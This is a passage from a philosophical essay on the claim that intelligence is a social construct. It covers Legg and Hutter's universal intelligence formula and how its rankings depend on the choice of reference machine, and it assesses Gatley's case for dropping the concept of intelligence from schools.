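A test maker also can't use the label to decide whether to add or remove a vocabulary question. The label is slightly more useful for explanation because it suggests looking for social causes, but those could include schools, parents, employers and newspapers.

A critic can also use the label to hint at where a definition came from, what people could have chosen instead and which values they built into it. The critic would then have to supply the details, which differ between definitions.

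| Definition | Origin | An alternative | A value built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfredson | She drafted it within two weeks for a newspaper, during the dispute over *The Bell Curve* | Include creativity or social skill | Learning quickly is better than learning slowly |
| Sternberg | He wanted to count success outside school as well as in it | Judge people by goals that they didn't choose | Any goal counts if it is one's own |
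| Legg and Hutter | They condensed psychologists' definitions into one that could apply to machines | Count only new goals | Doing fairly well at many things is better than excelling at one |

Each entry in the table is more informative than the label. The label can also be redundant, as with Sternberg's definition, which already mentions society and culture.

### An exact definition that contains a convention

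People who complain that psychologists lack a precise definition of intelligence might expect a mathematical one to leave no room for social choices. Legg and Hutter turned their definition into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

Υ is the intelligence of an agent *π*, and the other terms are:

- ***μ*, an environment.** This is anything that the agent can act on and that responds with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could describe, as long as the total reward in it can't exceed 1.
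- ***V*(*π*, *μ*), the expected reward.** This is the total reward that agent *π* would earn on average in environment *μ*, and it represents success at achieving goals.
- ***K*(*μ*), the complexity of the environment.** This is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−*K*(*μ*)), the weight.** Each extra bit of complexity halves how much an environment counts.

Legg and Hutter can't weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many. They give simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test, although it fits the evidence equally well.

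The formula gives sensible results for some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it can't exploit even the simplest pattern. One that keeps a table of which actions have worked, and usually repeats the best, scores higher than the random agent and also higher than Deep Blue, which would fail at almost everything except chess. Nobody can calculate an exact score, though, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment.

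The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter measure length on a *reference machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program, and someone has to choose which one. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 at cards, while agent B earns 0.5 and 1. On one machine, the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the card game takes 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. The scores are

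A: 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.119,
B: 0.5/8 + 1/32 ≈ 0.094.

On another machine, the card game takes 3 bits and the maze takes 5. A then scores about 0.053 and B about 0.141, so B is now the more intelligent agent, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter list freedom from subjective criteria among their measure's advantages, but they also admit that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They point out that the choice of machine can make only a limited difference. If a 10-bit program can translate between two machines in either direction, an environment's complexity will differ by at most 10 bits between them. But a difference of 10 bits can still change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

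Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when measured on its own reference machine. Whatever AIXI does first, there is an environment that gives no reward ever again after that action and the greatest possible reward after any other first action. Some reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also proved that an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score if the machine is chosen to suit it.

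These machines are contrived, so a defender of the formula can say that everyone should use a natural one. Shane Legg and Joel Veness tried this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which tested agents on a sample of programs from a very simple machine. Encouragingly, the first and only machine they tried gave sensible results, and minor changes to it made little difference. But no one has found a way to decide which machine is natural. Leike and Hutter considered requiring short translations to and from some standard machine, but saw that people would then have to choose the standard.

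A child who beats another on every question of an ordinary test comes out ahead however the questions are weighted, but Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent can beat another in every computable environment. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes its rival for doing something else. Legg and Hutter included every environment so that their definition wouldn't favor any culture or species, but as a result every ranking of agents depends on the weights.

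Leike and Hutter call the measure both "relative" and "entirely subjective". "Relative" is better because "entirely subjective" is too strong. Once people have fixed a reference machine, an agent's score doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the agent, and what the agent would earn in the maze doesn't depend on the machine at all. The formula shows that a definition can be exact and still contain a convention, so psychologists wouldn't get rid of convention just by agreeing on an exact definition.

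*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defends a different formula by arguing that it would measure a real physical quantity even if intelligence were not a natural kind. That may be true, but weight is also a real physical quantity, so calling this one intelligence requires a further reason.

Other definitions meant to cover machines also depend on choices among ideas about people. Gignac and Szodorai start with a person's capacity to deal with novelty, and for machines they replace human perception and thought with computer algorithms. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which places *g* above broad abilities such as reasoning and memory. What a well-educated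 adult can do depends partly on what schools teach. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the same model but argues that a serious weakness in one ability should lower the overall score more than it does in an ordinary average. For scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, but the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 30.

### Who learns something from the label

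Hacking thought there was no point in calling something a social construct unless people took it for granted. Psychologists who study intelligence don't take its definition for granted. They have read about the symposia of 1921 and 1986, and many have proposed their own definitions, so they already know that people could have defined intelligence differently.

According to Gatley, one British test provider describes its results as "perfect for parents evening as it shows potential clearly with objective information." A father shown these results may well conclude that his son has a fixed amount of one thing and that the school has measured it. Many people seem to think this way. Gatley quotes a 2012 book by Castles, who believes most Americans equate intelligence with IQ. The father would learn something from finding out that people chose what to test and that another test might give his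 son a different score.

But "intelligence is a social construct" is a poor way to tell him. He could take it to mean that his son's reading difficulties are imaginary, or that nobody is better at reasoning than anyone else. He might also learn more about the speaker than about the test. Hacking complained that the phrase had become a code that people use approvingly to show they are radical, or scorn to show they are reasonable.

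The label also doesn't help someone who already has a problem. Hacking thought that anorexia must be partly a social construction, since it is common only in some places and times, but he saw that this didn't help the girls who had it. Similarly, a boy who can't follow his math lessons needs better lessons, whatever the history of the word "intelligence".

### Four sentences to use instead

Someone who wants to say that intelligence is a social construct could replace the claim with one or more of these sentences, about the concept, the test, the differences between people and the ability itself:

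1. *People who grow up with different institutions group mental abilities differently.* Researchers can check this by asking people in different societies whom they call intelligent and why. The four Luo words for aspects of intelligence are evidence for it.
2. *Many people would have a noticeably different IQ if test makers had chosen other reasonable tasks.* Psychologists can check this by giving the same people two test batteries, and the usual correlation between batteries supports it.
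3. *Some people score higher than others because they had more schooling.* Changes in school-leaving laws provide good evidence for this, though they leave most of the differences between people unexplained.
4. *Vocabulary, arithmetic and reasoning would be less closely correlated if nobody went to school.* Nobody can abolish schools to find out, but researchers can test people who never attended one. They have studied too few such groups to know whether it is true.

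The fourth sentence is about what causes abilities to occur together. Someone who means that social relations are part of what intelligence *is* could say that a woman can become less intelligent just by moving abroad. Most English speakers would probably reject that claim.

A person could accept or reject each of the four numbered sentences independently, which makes 16 possible positions. "Intelligence is a social construct" could describe 15 of them, so a listener who hears only that label can rule out just the position that rejects all four sentences.

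### Dropping the concept from schools

Gatley asks whether schools should use the concept of intelligence, and none of the four sentences settles that. Her method is conceptual engineering. Philosophers who practice it judge a concept by asking what people use it for, whether it serves that purpose and whether the purpose is a good one. Haslanger distinguished this from clarifying what people ordinarily mean by a word, and from investigating what the word actually refers to.

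Gatley considers a concept defective for education if it isn't good for the pupil or isn't good for society. Like a medicine, a concept can serve its purpose and still have harmful side effects. She finds that schools and universities use the concept of intelligence to select people for scarce places and to decide which pupils need support, and she thinks both tasks are worth doing.

Her evidence of harm to pupils includes Castles's report that clients found it devastating to be labelled not smart. She also objects to the tests that some English counties use to select 11-year-olds for particular schools. A child who is ill that day, or whose parents couldn't pay for coaching, may lose a place. As evidence of harm to society, she cites a study of North Carolina scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test that she considers close to an intelligence test. After allowing for other factors,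 the researchers predicted that Black students would score 104 points lower than white students.

She also doubts that the tests are good at identifying who needs help. Swedish schools that used IQ to assign children to remedial classes found that they had to look into each child's circumstances as well. Dyslexic children need extra support, but dyslexia isn't correlated with intelligence.

Before recommending that schools drop the concept, Gatley considers three ways to repair it:

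- **Michael Hand** defines intelligence as an aptitude for activities that involve a lot of theory, such as explaining, planning and proving. Teachers would judge it by watching how pupils learn over time, not by testing them. Gatley replies that teachers have prejudices, and that pupils whom they consider unintelligent would suffer for it.
- **Howard Gardner** divides intelligence into several kinds, including musical and spatial. Gatley cites a 2006 study that found most of them to be correlated, so a child with a low score for one is likely to have low scores for others. She thinks schools would merely have more labels to give the same children.
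- **Catherine Malabou** treats intelligence as something that develops and that belongs to communities, not individuals. Gatley agrees that this would avoid the harms, but teachers couldn't use it to decide which pupil needs help.

Gatley argues that schools should instead judge pupils' *competence* in particular subjects or tasks. She imagines a girl who wants to study medicine. If a general test predicts low grades, her teacher can only tell her to lower her ambitions, but if she does badly on a science test, they can discuss what went wrong and how she might improve.

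This may be better for the girl, but competence depends on teaching. Suppose another applicant went to a school with no chemistry teacher. She would do badly on a chemistry exam, but a general test might show that she could catch up. Some supporters of the SAT defend it as a way to level out such differences between schools. Gatley rightly answers that general tests also reflect family advantages. But she doesn't show that subject exams reflect them any less, which she would need to do to recommend one over the other.

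In reply to the charge of bias, Gottfredson's 1994 statement holds that IQ scores predict equally accurately for all native-born, English-speaking Americans, whatever their race or class. Even if they do, that isn't enough to make selection by IQ fair. If poor schooling lowers both a pupil's test score and her later grades, the score will predict the grades accurately because she was disadvantaged both times. But the gap in North Carolina doesn't show whether the questions were biased or the students had unequal opportunities. If opportunities were unequal, dropping the test would hide the gap without closing it.

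Gatley also assumes that schools can do little to change a pupil's IQ. Gottfredson's statement says that people are not born with a fixed level of intelligence, though it adds that IQs change little after childhood. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's review found that schooling raises scores, so a teacher who treats a low score as permanent has misunderstood it. Gatley could reply that pupils and teachers will keep misunderstanding scores whatever psychologists write. In that case, schools should not give up the scores until someone has tested whether explaining them properly would prevent the harm.

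The hardest objection for Gatley to answer comes from Hand's observation that teachers can hardly fail to notice pupils who learn quickly in many subjects. Noticing this can help a teacher. If a boy learns everything easily except reading, his teacher has a reason to look for a specific problem. Gatley can reply that the teacher only needs to compare his competence in reading with his competence in math and history. But his trouble with reading is surprising in light of those subjects only if abilities usually go together, and that is much of what people mean by general ability. Teachers would probably still make this inference if they stopped using the word "intelligence".

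Neither Gatley's argument nor these replies depend on whether intelligence is a social construct. Even if a single brain process explained every difference in intelligence, and no social practice affected it, the concept would still fail her test if pupils lost confidence and opportunities when schools measured it. She would have no complaint if intelligence were as conventional as school sports-day teams and nobody were worse off for being put in one group or another. Gatley also limits her conclusion to education and makes no claim about how psychologists or employers should use the word. Researchers could test her case by randomly assigning some schools to stop giving pupils target grades based on general tests, then comparing the pupils' confidence, results and university places with those at other schools.
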